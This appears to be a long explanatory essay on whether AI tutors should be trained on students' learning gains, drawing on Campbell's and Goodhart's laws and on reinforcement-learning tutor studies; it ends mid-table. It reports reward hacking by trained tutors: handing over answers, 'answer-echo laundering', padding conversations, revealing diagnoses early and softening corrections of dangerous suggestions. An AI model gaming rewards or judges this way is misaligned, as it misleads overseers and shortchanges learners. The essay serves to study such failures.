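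Studies that measure learning have had mixed but fairly hopeful results. Adak and colleagues conclude that AI tutors can improve learning when they structure their help well. They also describe a conversational tutor, Ruffle&Riley, which students found more engaging than reading but which did not teach them significantly more in the short term.

Northcutt and colleagues measured both teaching practice and learning gains for the same AI tutors, so their study could in principle show whether scores for good teaching predict learning. They ranked the tutors on lesson plans, practice problems, and how often six recommended habits appeared in conversations. Anthropic's Opus models did well in all three rankings. But one version of Opus ranked first of twelve tutors in learning gains, with 16.0 percentage points, while another ranked tenth, with 12.6.

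This does not prove that the teaching scores are useless. The tutors' average gains differed by four points at most, and each average was uncertain by at least two points either way. The expert ratings clearly distinguished most of the tutors, but the gains were too noisy to show whether those differences mattered for learning.

Some AI tutors with poor teaching scores still produced gains similar to those of human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed helped, because in the math sessions faster replies were associated with more messages from students, more correct practice and larger gains. Median reply times ranged from 1.9 to 31 seconds, a difference that a grader who reads only the transcript would miss. Speed can't be the whole explanation, though, since the slowest tutor had the second-highest gain.

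The goals of learning gains and good teaching practice may also conflict less than their supporters suggest, because one tutor trained only on a simulated student's gains learned to teach in ways close to those an expert rubric recommends.

### Unreliable judges and imperfect models

A tutor rewarded for good practice can still learn to score well without teaching well. The six-habit score from Northcutt and colleagues gives full credit for a habit that appears once in a conversation, which they acknowledge favors tutors who write more. A tutor trained on this score could show each habit once and lecture for the rest of the conversation. This did not happen in their study because they used the score only to describe tutors, but reinforcement learning would quite likely produce this behavior.

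A language model that grades replies can recognize more than a fixed rule can, but it also makes mistakes. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks with those of human graders. Agreement ranged from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), partly because there were few transcripts and some of the habits rarely appeared in them.

The judge in TutorMoments was much better at detecting support than challenge. It detected only 55% of the challenges that teachers identified. A tutor trained on its judgments would get no credit for many good challenges and would learn to make the kinds the judge detects.

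The judge may also miss the same problems as the tutor. A model that mistakes a confusing hint for a helpful one when it teaches may make the same mistake when it grades. In TutorMoments, Claude models played the student, and Claude Opus 4.8 was both the judge and one of the tutors. Zhang and colleagues note that models may also prefer their own writing. Claude's high scores may still be accurate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than it did at supporting students. Adak and colleagues recommend checking automated judges against human judgments and testing any claim about learning on real students.

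Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. In TutorMoments, experienced teachers often disagreed about what the tutor should do at a given moment. When more than one teacher gave an opinion, they all agreed 68% of the time on whether to support the student and 63% of the time on whether to push.

The human tutors in the transcripts, who were trained volunteers and college students, are an even more doubtful model to copy. They pushed students appropriately in only 18% of the moments that called for it. Explaining, demonstrating or solving the problem jointly made up 17.7% of their moves, not counting the times they simply supplied an answer or a step. These figures probably make the tutors look worse than they were, because the teachers were told to pick out moments that went badly.

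Google had the same difficulty when it trained an early tutor on human examples. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) describes 100 conversations between learners and teaching experts, which the developers used for their first model and then dropped. The experts often talked about their own feelings and experiences, and some were not very good at tutoring by chat.

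## The case for measuring gains without making them the target

An AI tutor can learn to satisfy a rubric or raise test scores without teaching well. Some people therefore want developers to measure and publish learning gains, but not to use them to train tutors, choose among tutors, or decide how much anyone is paid.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Donald Campbell, a psychologist who helped found the study of whether social programs work, gave the classic statement of the worry behind this view. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure they will be under to corrupt it, and that the number will then tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

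Campbell described two kinds of damage, and either can happen without the other: the measure can become less accurate, and the work it measures can get worse. In an example from an article in Education Next, an American education magazine, every school spends three weeks preparing for a test. The scores still show fairly accurately which students know most, because all of them had the same preparation. But every student has lost three weeks of ordinary lessons, and checking only the accuracy of the scores would not reveal that loss.

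Campbell compared voting and census figures in Chicago to show how pressure affects the reliability of a number. The vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had hardly been used for political decisions until recently.

Campbell's example from education closely resembles an AI tutor trained on learning gains. In Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling students with teaching machines and individualized lessons, and were paid according to how much each student's test scores rose. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They defended this by saying that they had agreed to raise scores on that test and had done so.

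Campbell still thought achievement tests could be valuable when teachers aimed at general competence. He said the evidence for his law was mostly anecdotal, but researchers have since measured how far scores can rise beyond what students know.

The British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about money in 1975. Central banks had begun to target the growth of the money supply to control inflation, and each bank picked the measure of money that had tracked national income most closely. Within a few years many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, and in most countries the one the bank had relied on broke down especially badly. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. He meant this as a throwaway line. The version most people quote,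 "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's 1997 restatement.

Goodhart adds that officials who set a target want to show they have met it, so they may ignore signs that people are manipulating the results. An AI company that sets the target for its own tutor and reports the results has the same temptation.

Campbell wanted governments to run many more randomized experiments and to compare programs by their results, although these laws are often quoted as reasons to stop using test results for decisions. He opposed using such evaluations to judge individual people, partly because people whose careers are at stake will sabotage them. He also wanted outsiders to check the numbers, since an outside evaluator had uncovered the cheating in Texarkana. A school district that runs its own trial of two finished tutors and keeps the better one is doing roughly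 what Campbell recommended. A company that pays its staff according to its tutor's published effect size is much closer to the arrangement in Texarkana.

### Rewarding one task when a job has several

Neither law indicates how much pressure is too much. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom worked out when rewarding measured results does more harm than good. One of their main examples is paying teachers by test scores.

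In one model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which is untested. The school wants students to learn both, and it pays the teacher a fixed wage plus a bonus based on test scores. The teacher enjoys a certain amount of work, so they would put some effort into both even without a bonus.

Suppose a teacher on a fixed wage spends 4 hours a week on tested skills and 4 hours on discussion and writing, which the test does not cover. An hour on tested skills is worth 1 point to the students, and an hour on discussion and writing is worth 3. The school then offers a bonus for high scores. The teacher works longer, but gets tired and gives up half an hour of discussion and writing for every extra hour on tested skills. The table shows what happens to the value for students, and compares it with a case where the two tasks help each other,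 so that every extra hour on tested skills adds half an hour to the rest:

| Bonus | Tasks compete: tested + untested hours | Value | Tasks help each other: tested + untested hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 4 | 16 | 4 + 4 | 16 |
| Small | 6 + 3 | 15 | 6 + 5 | 21 |
| Large | 8 + 2 | 14 | 8 + 6 | 26 |

When the tasks compete, the large bonus gets the school two more hours of work and higher test scores, but the students are worse off. The same bonus makes the students much better off when the tasks help each other, as they might if, for example, fluent readers are easier to teach in a discussion.

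For a perfectly accurate test, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus comes down to this:

best bonus = value of a tested hour − (value of an untested hour × untested hours lost for each extra tested hour)

With competing tasks, the formula gives 1 − (3 × 0.5), or −0.5. A negative bonus would pay the teacher for low scores, which any teacher could produce without effort, so the school does best to offer no bonus. With tasks that help each other, the lost half-hour becomes a gain and the best bonus is 1 + (3 × 0.5), or 2.5. The formula also counts the cost of the teacher's extra effort, which keeps the bonus from being higher. A noisy test makes the best bonus smaller if the teacher dislikes risk. But when tasks compete, a fixed wage is best even if the test has no noise, so a more accurate test of the same skills would not help.

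Whether a bonus is worth paying therefore depends on whether the tasks compete, and by how much. If an hour of discussion and writing were worth less than 2 points instead of 3, some bonus would be worth paying even though it displaced some of that work. At the other extreme, if the teacher cares only about the total amount of work, any bonus moves all of the effort to the tested skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why homeowners seldom include a penalty for delay in a remodeling contract, since the builder could finish on time by being careless about everything the owner can't measure.

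An AI tutor does not get tired, but the student's time is still limited. A student who spends ten minutes drilling likely test questions has ten fewer minutes to explain an idea or try an unfamiliar problem. A tutor that learns to raise scores by adding drill has the same effect as the teacher in the first half of the table.

The model's case for a fixed wage is also weaker for AI tutors because it assumes that teachers will do a reasonable amount of the unmeasured work anyway. The closest equivalent for a language model is to leave its existing habits alone, but in TutorMoments, leading models given only plain instructions rarely challenged students who were ready for more. A developer who chooses not to reward learning gains still has to find another way to improve those habits.

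Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another on a fixed wage. A school could similarly teach basic skills with an AI tutor optimized on test gains and leave discussion and writing to a salaried teacher. It would need a firm timetable, because if the tutor were good at raising scores, the school would have a reason to give it more and more of the day.

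### Choosing a measure as choosing an aim

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the school knows what the unmeasured work is worth, but the philosopher of education Gert Biesta thinks people have stopped discussing that question. In *Good Education in an Age of Measurement* (2010), he distinguishes three purposes of education. Qualification gives people the knowledge and skills to do things. Socialization brings them into existing communities and traditions, such as a profession or a democracy. Subjectification means becoming an independent person who can think and act without simply following those traditions.

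Learning gains almost always concern qualification. Biesta objects that schools tend to ask which method is most effective without asking what it is effective for. A school that adopts a test score as its target has in practice answered the second question, often without anyone noticing there was a choice.

Suppose a student asks a history tutor whether the textbook is right that a certain war was unavoidable. The tutor could spend twenty minutes helping the student compare sources and build an argument, or it could explain the answer examiners expect and go on to the next topic, which would probably raise the student's score more. Better tests could measure some of what the student learns from the longer discussion, but people would first have to agree that it should count. Trials can't settle that disagreement because it is about what history lessons are for.

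The three purposes also support one another, as Biesta accepts. A student who can't read or do arithmetic will find it hard to become independent in any useful sense. It seems unfair to expect an algebra tutor that students use for half an hour a day to serve every purpose of education, when they have teachers and classmates for the rest of the day. Biesta's argument becomes more important as AI takes over more of the school day, but a school can't use it to determine whether a particular tutor is doing harm.

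### Teachers' effects on behavior

Research on human teachers gives some idea of how much tests can miss. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), the economist Kirabo Jackson estimated how ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina affected their students' test scores and behavior. *The Full Measure of a Teacher* (Jackson, 2019), a summary for general readers, describes data on about 574,000 students in 872 high schools between 2005 and 2012. Jackson measured behavior with an index that combined each student's absences, suspensions, grades and on-time promotion to tenth grade.

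The first step was to see how well each measure predicted whether a student would graduate from high school on time. The second was to estimate each teacher's value-added, meaning the teacher's effect on students after adjusting for their earlier results and background. Jackson calculated it once for test scores and once for behavior. To avoid bias, Jackson judged each teacher by results with students in other years. The figures below show the change in a student's chance of graduating on time, in percentage points:

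| One SD higher on | Student's own result | Teacher's value-added |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | +1.9 | +0.12 |
| Behavior index | +15.8 | +1.46 |

If 1,000 students had a teacher who was one standard deviation better than average at improving behavior, about 15 more of them would graduate on time. With a teacher who was one standard deviation better at raising test scores, only about one more would.

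The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to test scores. Students have to pass their courses to graduate, and the behavior index already includes grades and promotion, so the index partly measures an early stage of the same outcome. Graduation is also only one outcome that schools want. Jackson cites other research in which teachers who raised test scores made their students more likely to go to college and have a job as adults. Still, the result shows that teachers have important effects that their students' test scores barely reflect.

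It also suggests that the two kinds of work don't compete, since teachers who were good at one were slightly more likely to be good at the other. Among the third of teachers who did least for behavior, nearly 40% were above average at raising test scores, compared with 58% of the third who did most. Petek and Pope (2017) also found only a weak correlation between test and non-test measures of teacher quality, using data on more than a million students in Los Angeles. They simulated removing the weakest teachers, and most long-term outcomes improved by over 50% more when the policy used both kinds of measure than when it used test scores alone.

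A school that chose teachers by test scores would therefore do little harm to students' behavior, but it would miss many of the teachers who improve it. Rewarding teachers for scores could have a different effect, because they might change how they spend their time. Similarly, training an AI tutor on test gains might make it worse at other things, while choosing among finished tutors by those gains does not.

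Jackson recommends using both measures but warns against simply paying teachers for improving the behavior index. Teachers could raise it by inflating grades or not reporting misconduct, so Campbell's law would apply to it too. As one alternative, Jackson suggests rewarding teachers for their students' behavior in the following year, when those teachers no longer control the records.

It is less clear that AI tutors have effects of this kind. A ninth-grade teacher sees the same students for a whole year and can notice when one stops coming. A chatbot that students use for homework may hardly affect attendance.

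### A trial in which grades fell

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Maryland reported what looked like a serious unmeasured harm from an AI tutor. The university had developed the tutor to answer questions using an instructor's own course materials. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the provost asked education researcher Jing Liu to study it before the university offered it to all 40,000 students.

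*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in the fall of 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half of them to give their students an AI tutor. When the researchers compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor. Participation in the university's online learning system was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated grade losses were larger for students who were the first in their family to attend college. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have displaced other learning activities, which is the kind of competition between activities that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

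The education researcher Brendan Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused this, because only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses. The assistant also did little tutoring. By default it answered questions directly, and only two instructors had it set to guide students toward an answer at the end of the term.

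A rough calculation supports Bartanen's doubts. If the assistant harmed only the 15% of students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or 2.5 SD, to lower the average by 0.37 SD. A drop that large would move a typical student nearly to the bottom of the class. Their participation would have had to fall by 6 SD, which is hardly possible.

UMD's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, the university's own summary, reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but did not use it. So either the assistant affected students who never opened it, or something else caused the difference. Liu and colleagues point to the wider use of AI at the university and in society. An instructor who promotes an AI assistant might, for instance, make students feel freer to use ChatGPT for their assignments. The difference could also come from the instructors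 themselves. With only 15 in each group, a few strict graders or a few who rarely used the online system could change the averages a lot, so the trial is less precise than it looks from the number of students.

The university concluded that giving students access to a tool does not by itself teach them, and it now advises instructors to use the assistant as a structured supplement. This is a sensible response to a doubtful result. Under a rule that automatically dropped any tutor whose students got lower grades, the university would have dropped the assistant, even though it may not have caused the 0.37 SD difference. People who want to measure gains without making them the target want educators to respond to a bad result by finding out what happened.

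### What developers would use instead

Supporters of optimizing on learning gains point out that a company that doesn't use gains to choose between versions of its tutor will still use some other measure. That measure will probably be engagement or sales, which are under even more commercial pressure than test scores.

Engagement and confidence can improve without any learning. UMass Amherst describes a study in which an economics professor encouraged one section of a course to use AI tools with structured guidance and barred another from using them. The students with AI were more engaged and more confident, but their exam scores were no better. With only 57 students, the study could easily have missed a gain of 0.3 SD, so it is weak evidence that the tools taught nothing. But a company that looked only at engagement would have reported a success. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most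 With Tutoring?* reports a similar finding from a research brief, that adding human oversight to AI tutors helps engagement but not achievement.

Published scores are also hard to keep from becoming targets, since schools will tend to buy the highest-scoring tutors. Keeping the scores secret would prevent this, but then no one could use them to choose a tutor.

A more workable version of the view would set a minimum for test gains. A school could reject any tutor whose students learn less than they would with a textbook, and choose among the rest on other grounds, such as cost or teachers' judgment. Companies would still have a reason to cheat to reach the minimum, but much less reason to push scores higher. But the school would ignore real differences between the tutors that pass. If one raised scores by 0.05 SD and another by 0.25 SD, most parents would want the school to take that into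 account.

People who favor optimizing on gains can also argue that these outcomes usually rise together. For example, AEI's *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, a commentary from an American think tank, emphasizes that students with the adaptive sequence in the Taipei programming course made more attempts and had better interactions as well as higher exam scores. Jackson's teachers also showed a slight tendency in this direction.

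An experiment with undergraduates was less encouraging. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had students learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. On later tests without AI, those who had used it scored 0.27 SD higher on factual and conceptual knowledge, but the quality of their unaided essays, a measure of higher-order skills, changed little. The experiment did not find that knowledge rose at the expense of essay quality, but a developer who looked only at the knowledge test would have thought that AI improved learning in general.

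None of these studies trained a tutor to raise test scores, so they can't rule out a conflict that appears only with such training. Two skills may improve together while a tutor is getting better at teaching, but once it runs out of easy improvements and turns to drill, one skill may improve at the expense of the other. A developer who trains on test gains could check for this by also having students write essays or solve unfamiliar problems, and keeping those results out of the reward. If those other results began to fall while the rewarded score kept rising, the developer would have good reason to stop.

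## What tutors learn when a simulated student's gain is the reward

Several research groups have trained AI tutors using simulated students' test gains as the reward. Their experiments show which shortcuts this reward encourages, because researchers can read the conversations and count how often a tutor gives the answer away. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how much real students would learn.

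### One round of training

The simplest example is TutorRL, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues built from two fairly small language models. One is the tutor, and the other, Llama 3.1 8B, plays the student and stays the same throughout. The researchers picked 10,000 math problems that this student solves between 1% and 60% of the time on its own, so a tutor has room to help.

In each round, the two models talk about one problem for up to 16 messages. Half the time the student starts with an attempt, and otherwise the tutor starts by asking for one. After the conversation, the student tries the problem several times, and the share of correct answers is its solve rate. Another language model reads the conversation and judges whether the tutor was helpful and whether it gave away the solution. The reward combines the solve rate with these two judgments.

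The tutor has eight separate conversations about the same problem, so that each conversation's reward can be compared with the average. If the average is 0.50, the algorithm makes everything the tutor wrote in a conversation that earned 0.80 slightly more likely in future, and everything it wrote in one that earned 0.20 slightly less likely. Every message in a conversation gets the same credit, so a useful question becomes more likely only because, over many rounds, it appears more often in conversations with high rewards than in those with low ones.

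In a later project by some of the same researchers, a typical training run used about 25,600 conversations and took 10 to 12 hours.

### Why giving the answer away pays

TutorRL tests the student on the problem it has just discussed, with the whole conversation still in view. If the tutor has written down the answer, the student only has to copy it. The easiest way for the tutor to raise the solve rate is therefore answer handover, which means giving the student the solution or leaving only a trivial step.

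Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried to prevent this with a penalty:

reward = solve rate after the conversation − penalty if the judge objects

Suppose careful questioning would bring the solve rate to 55%, and giving the answer would bring it to 95%. Without a penalty, the tutor's reward is 0.55 for questioning and 0.95 for giving the answer. A penalty of 0.25 for giving the answer lowers that reward to 0.70, which is still higher than the reward for questioning. A penalty of 0.75 lowers it to 0.20, which makes questioning the better choice.

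The researchers trained tutors with different penalties and tried them on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate, in points | Conversations with the solution given away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Penalty of 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
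| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Rewarded for the judge's approval alone | 7.6 | 3.4% |

The tutor trained without a penalty gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations, three times as often as before training. It also produced the largest gain of all the trained tutors, so a developer who looked only at the gain would have chosen it.

A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the handover and lowered the gain by about five points. Larger penalties mostly reduced both further, but not steadily, so some of the differences between neighboring rows are probably due to chance. We also can't tell from the table how much the penalties reduced learning. The gain fell by 15 points between no penalty and the largest one, but some of those points came from copying, and a test taken with the answer in view does not separate copying from learning.

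A penalty works only if the judge detects the behavior it is meant to discourage. Tutors trained with a low penalty often did the student's thinking without stating the answer, such as by reducing the problem to fragments like "2+3=?". They did this even when their instructions told them not to.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues redesigned the test so that it would no longer reward handover. They used it to train EDUARDO, a family of tutors with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Llama 3.1 8B again played the student.

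In the new test, the student gets a problem it has not discussed with the tutor. A language model wrote a variant of each tutored problem by changing the numbers or the story. For example, if the tutoring covers the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test asks for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, so remembering the first does not help. The researchers kept a variant only if the model that wrote it could solve it again from scratch and if it was about as hard for the student as the original. They ended up with 8,671 pairs of problems.

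Before the test, the researchers also use a program to replace each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)", so the student has only its own messages to work from. The tutor can therefore raise the score only by getting the student to write something useful. If the tutor explained how to find prime factors and the student replied "OK, thanks", that reply is no help on the test. But a student that divided 85,085 by 5, then by 7, then by 11 has a method it can apply to 34,034.

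The tutor can still get the answer past the masking by stating it and asking the student to repeat it. Macina and colleagues saw tutors do this during development and named it "answer-echo laundering". They also saw tutors fill the conversation with empty remarks and collect the reward for whatever the student worked out alone.

To rule out such behavior, they added two pass-or-fail gates. A judge model votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides. The tutor fails the correctness gate if it makes a mathematical error, rejects a correct step, leaves a student's mistake unaddressed, or asks the student to repeat words it supplied. It fails the handover gate if it states the answer before the student has, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves only arithmetic to do. The handover rules also apply to hints phrased as questions, since "what do you get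 when you factor out x?" already tells the student to factor.

If the tutor passes both gates, its reward is based on the normalized gain. For a student who solves 40% of attempts before the conversation and 55% after it, this is:

(0.55 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.25

If the student does worse after the conversation, the reward is simply the drop in the solve rate. The formula also discounts positive gains when the tutor is long-winded. Each message has a budget of 150 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and a message that exceeds it counts for less:

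discount = 1 ÷ (1 + (tokens over budget ÷ 150)²)

A similar discount applies when the tutor's private reasoning runs past 512 tokens per message. If the tutor fails either gate, it gets −0.2 whatever the gain. These invented conversations show how the rules work together:

| Conversation | Solve rate before | Solve rate after | Gates | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, useful questions | 40% | 55% | Passed | 0.25 |
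| The same gain, with 225 tokens in every message | 40% | 55% | Passed | 0.20 |
| Confusing questions | 40% | 30% | Passed | −0.10 |
| Answer given away | 40% | 90% | Failed | −0.20 |

TutorRL subtracts its penalty from the solve rate, so a high enough solve rate can make up for a small penalty. In EDUARDO, a failed gate cancels the whole gain, however large. The researchers could therefore use the same settings for tutors of every size, without searching for the right penalty.

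### Handover that the score did not register

To find out what each part of the design does, Macina and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter tutor with one part missing each time. They gave every version the same test, which used new problems and hid the tutor's words. They also had a scoring model compare the tutors' replies with those of human teachers at the same points in other conversations.

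| Version of the tutor | Simulated gain | Handover | Reply scored above the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Trained without the gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Trained without the new problem | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Trained without hiding the tutor's words | +0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the gates, handover roughly doubled while the gain barely changed. The 95% intervals for the two gains overlap almost entirely (0.21 to 0.29 and 0.20 to 0.27), while those for handover are far apart (27% to 35% and 57% to 65%). Anyone reading the conversations would notice the difference, but the gain used to train the tutor barely reflects it.

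Macina and colleagues explain that this student gains about 0.24 whether it works out a solution or copies one. The new test no longer rewarded the tutor for handing over solutions, but it had not penalized this either, so nothing in training pushed the tutor to stop. They conclude that a learning-gain reward is the right objective for a tutor but is not enough by itself.

The simulated student did just as well on a new problem after handover, but this is at least as much a reason to doubt the simulated student as to stop worrying about handover. Handover may be harmless for Llama, which can pick up a method from a solution it has copied. It is risky to assume the same of teenagers, since high school students in Turkey did worse on an exam after practicing with a chatbot that gave them answers.

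The 13% in the last row is not a success either. That version often used up its token limit on private reasoning, so 27% of its messages reached the student blank and couldn't reveal anything.

These comparisons come from a single training run of each version, at one model size. A second run might change the ranking of versions that scored close together, though a 30-point gap in handover is probably too large to be luck. The gates are also imperfect, since the full 4-billion-parameter tutor still gave the solution away in 31% of conversations. The 27-billion-parameter tutor did so in 9%, the same rate as before training. The clearest improvement was in a 14-billion-parameter model, whose handover rate fell from 98% to 32%.

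The reported handover rate also depends heavily on who measures it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reported that the untrained model behind TutorRL gave away 29% of solutions, while Macina and colleagues reported 93%. The later project used a different judge, different conversations, and a strict rule against naming the method too early. A low handover rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule behind it.

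The simulated gain was also a poor way to choose among finished tutors. Nearly all the competent tutors scored between 0.19 and 0.29, and the model that gave away 93% of solutions still scored 0.14. Macina and colleagues therefore base their claims about teaching quality on separate benchmarks.

### What the tutor did more often, and what it stopped doing

On those benchmarks, the reward appears to have changed how the tutor teaches. The researchers classified the moves of the 27-billion-parameter tutor in 100 situations from TutorMoments, the benchmark built from real lessons, using only plain instructions:

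| Share of the tutor's moves | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify an answer | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Encouragement | 1.7% | 2.0% |

In one situation, a student had to say which of two sequences was arithmetic. Katie added 2 each time and Tom multiplied by 2. The untrained model explained the difference and told the student to tick option B, and the student replied "Okay." The trained tutor asked what the key difference was, and the student explained that adding makes a sequence arithmetic while multiplying makes it geometric.

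Leading models use a particular mix of teaching moves when their instructions include the benchmark's rubric. The trained tutor came closer to that mix than any model without the rubric did. In this case, rewarding gains and rewarding good practice led to similar teaching.

However, the tutor did not learn good teaching from the student's scores alone. The gates penalized supplying answers and many kinds of explanation, and the training instructions told the tutor that students remember best what they choose, work out and "put into their own words". The rise in requests for justification is better evidence that rewarding the gain influenced the tutor, since it could have passed the gates with hints or analogies instead. The researchers did not repeat this analysis on a tutor trained without the gates, so it is unclear how much each part contributed.

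Training also eliminated moves that asked the student to work independently. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help and let students try problems alone, which helps them on later problems. In training, each conversation covers one problem and ends with a test, so the tutor gets no reward for a benefit that would appear later. Encouragement stayed rare for a similar reason, as the tutor gets no reward for it and the simulated student can work without it.

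These habits were also hard to change afterward. When the researchers added the rubric to the instructions, the untrained version of the tutor changed its behavior a great deal, but the trained one hardly changed. With the rubric, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.92 for challenging students and the trained tutor scored 0.67, although their scores had been nearly equal with plain instructions. A school that wanted EDUARDO to set more independent work might not get it by changing the instructions alone.

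### The spoiler shortcut in a medical tutor

Tutors can learn to hand over answers outside math too. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor trained to guide groups of simulated medical students through a diagnosis, as a senior doctor does on a ward round. In early experiments, the reward emphasized whether the group reached the correct diagnosis. The tutor learned to reveal it too early, which the researchers call the "spoiler shortcut". The group scored well without having to examine the evidence or discuss what else might be wrong with the patient.

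Rewarding friendliness caused a different problem. The tutor became so agreeable that it sometimes softened or avoided corrections when a student suggested something dangerous.

He and colleagues responded by replacing the early rewards with a detailed rubric that scored the tutor's questioning, analysis of each student and medical accuracy. A serious safety or formatting failure overrode all the other scores and carried a 15-point penalty. Such failures fell from 8–12% of the tutor's attempts early in training to under 2%. The tutor later received the highest average rating in a study with 200 medical students, which shows that they liked it but doesn't show whether they learned more from it. By then the researchers had largely stopped rewarding the outcome, so their final tutor supports rewarding good teaching practice with firm limits.

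### Limits on what the tutor may do

Most of these remedies penalize bad behavior. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) instead tested a method that restricts the tutor's choices during training. The tutor is an algorithm that selects what a simulated student works on next, and its reward is based on engagement rather than test gains. It can therefore earn a high reward by keeping the student busy with material that teaches little.

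Their method locks each topic until the student has mastered its prerequisites. The algorithm must also keep three problems below limits set by the developer: too little progress, too little mental effort, and engagement without learning. Whenever one exceeds its limit, the training procedure increases the penalty for it until it comes down.

In their smallest test, an algorithm chooses between an activity that earns 1 point and teaches nothing and one that earns 0.6 points and teaches something. An algorithm trained without limits chose the useless activity 99.9% of the time, while one trained with limits almost never did. Blocking the useless activity only after training worked badly because the algorithm had never learned to choose the useful one.

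In larger simulations, the researchers used an index that is high when the algorithm gets high engagement while breaking the limits. Their method lowered the index from 69.9 to 44.5 in a 15-topic course and from 70.5 to 39.2 in a 25-topic course. In the smaller course, it also reduced the engagement reward by about 5%. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward had no effect in either course. The researchers tried five penalty sizes in the larger course and found that the student's mastery rose so slowly that the adjustment at each step was close to zero.

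Olukola and Rahimi also built simulations from the records of two online learning platforms, in Taiwan and China. Their method raised estimated mastery by 18% and 54%, but no live students took part. The Chinese result deserves particular caution because its figures for training without limits match those from the invented 15-topic course on every measure, even though the Chinese simulation has 14 topics and supposedly uses different data.

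The simulations suggest that a firm limit can work where a penalty fails. They provide no direct evidence about tutors rewarded for test gains, which can take a different shortcut. A tutor that drills likely test questions may respect every prerequisite and still produce a misleading score.

### What a simulated student cannot do

Unlike a person, the simulated student in TutorRL and EDUARDO improves only while it has the tutoring conversation to read. Its weights stay fixed, so if a researcher deletes the conversation, the student is back where it started. A delayed test would be pointless, because a student that still had the conversation would do as well after a month as after a minute. Since forgetting never lowers the student's score, training doesn't reward the tutor for teaching in a way that people remember.

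A simulated student also can't get tired or lose interest. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw how this can distort a tutor in *PEARL*, where they gave simulated students profiles that included attention and perseverance, and rewarded a tutor for the quality of its teaching. The average conversation grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, and the tutor's quality scores rose with it. A bored 13-year-old might have left much earlier, but the researchers had to add a penalty for length to bring the average back down to 6.9 rounds.

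Developers can instruct a language model to act confused or bored, but a capable model that acts confused about fractions can still solve the problems, and may "learn" implausibly fast. Macina and colleagues avoided this by using a weaker model that makes mistakes without being told to, because it can't reliably solve the problems. They measured its starting solve rate before any conversation, so the tutor can't improve its reward by making the student look worse at the start. But a language model's mistakes may need different help from a child's.

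A tutor trained on one simulated student may also learn what works only on that model. The EDUARDO results suggest that this was not the main reason for the tutor's improvement, because it still did well in the TutorMoments tests, which used a different student model. In conversations led by human teachers, the scoring model rated the smallest tutor's reply above the teacher's 78% of the time, up from 30% before training. Gains were less consistent for the largest tutor, which rose from 82% to 89% on one set of conversations but fell from 84% to 82% on another. All of these tests used language models to assess the teaching, so they show that the tutor's style carries over to new conversations, but not that people learn from it.

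Adak and colleagues list other ways a simulation can mislead. The student may have access to the answer or reveal details of its assigned profile, and a model that serves as both student and judge may favor the same behavior in both roles. Such flaws tend to make the tutor look better than it is, so more simulated conversations make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

### Comparisons with real learners

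Researchers can check a simulated student by giving it the start of a real tutoring conversation and comparing its next message with what the student actually wrote. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with math conversations from Eedi. They tested GPT-4.1 with instructions taken almost unchanged from TutorRL. They also trained a smaller model on real students' messages and then on its own best imitations of them.

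| How often the simulated reply matched the real one | GPT-4.1 with instructions | Smaller model trained on student data |
|---|---|---|
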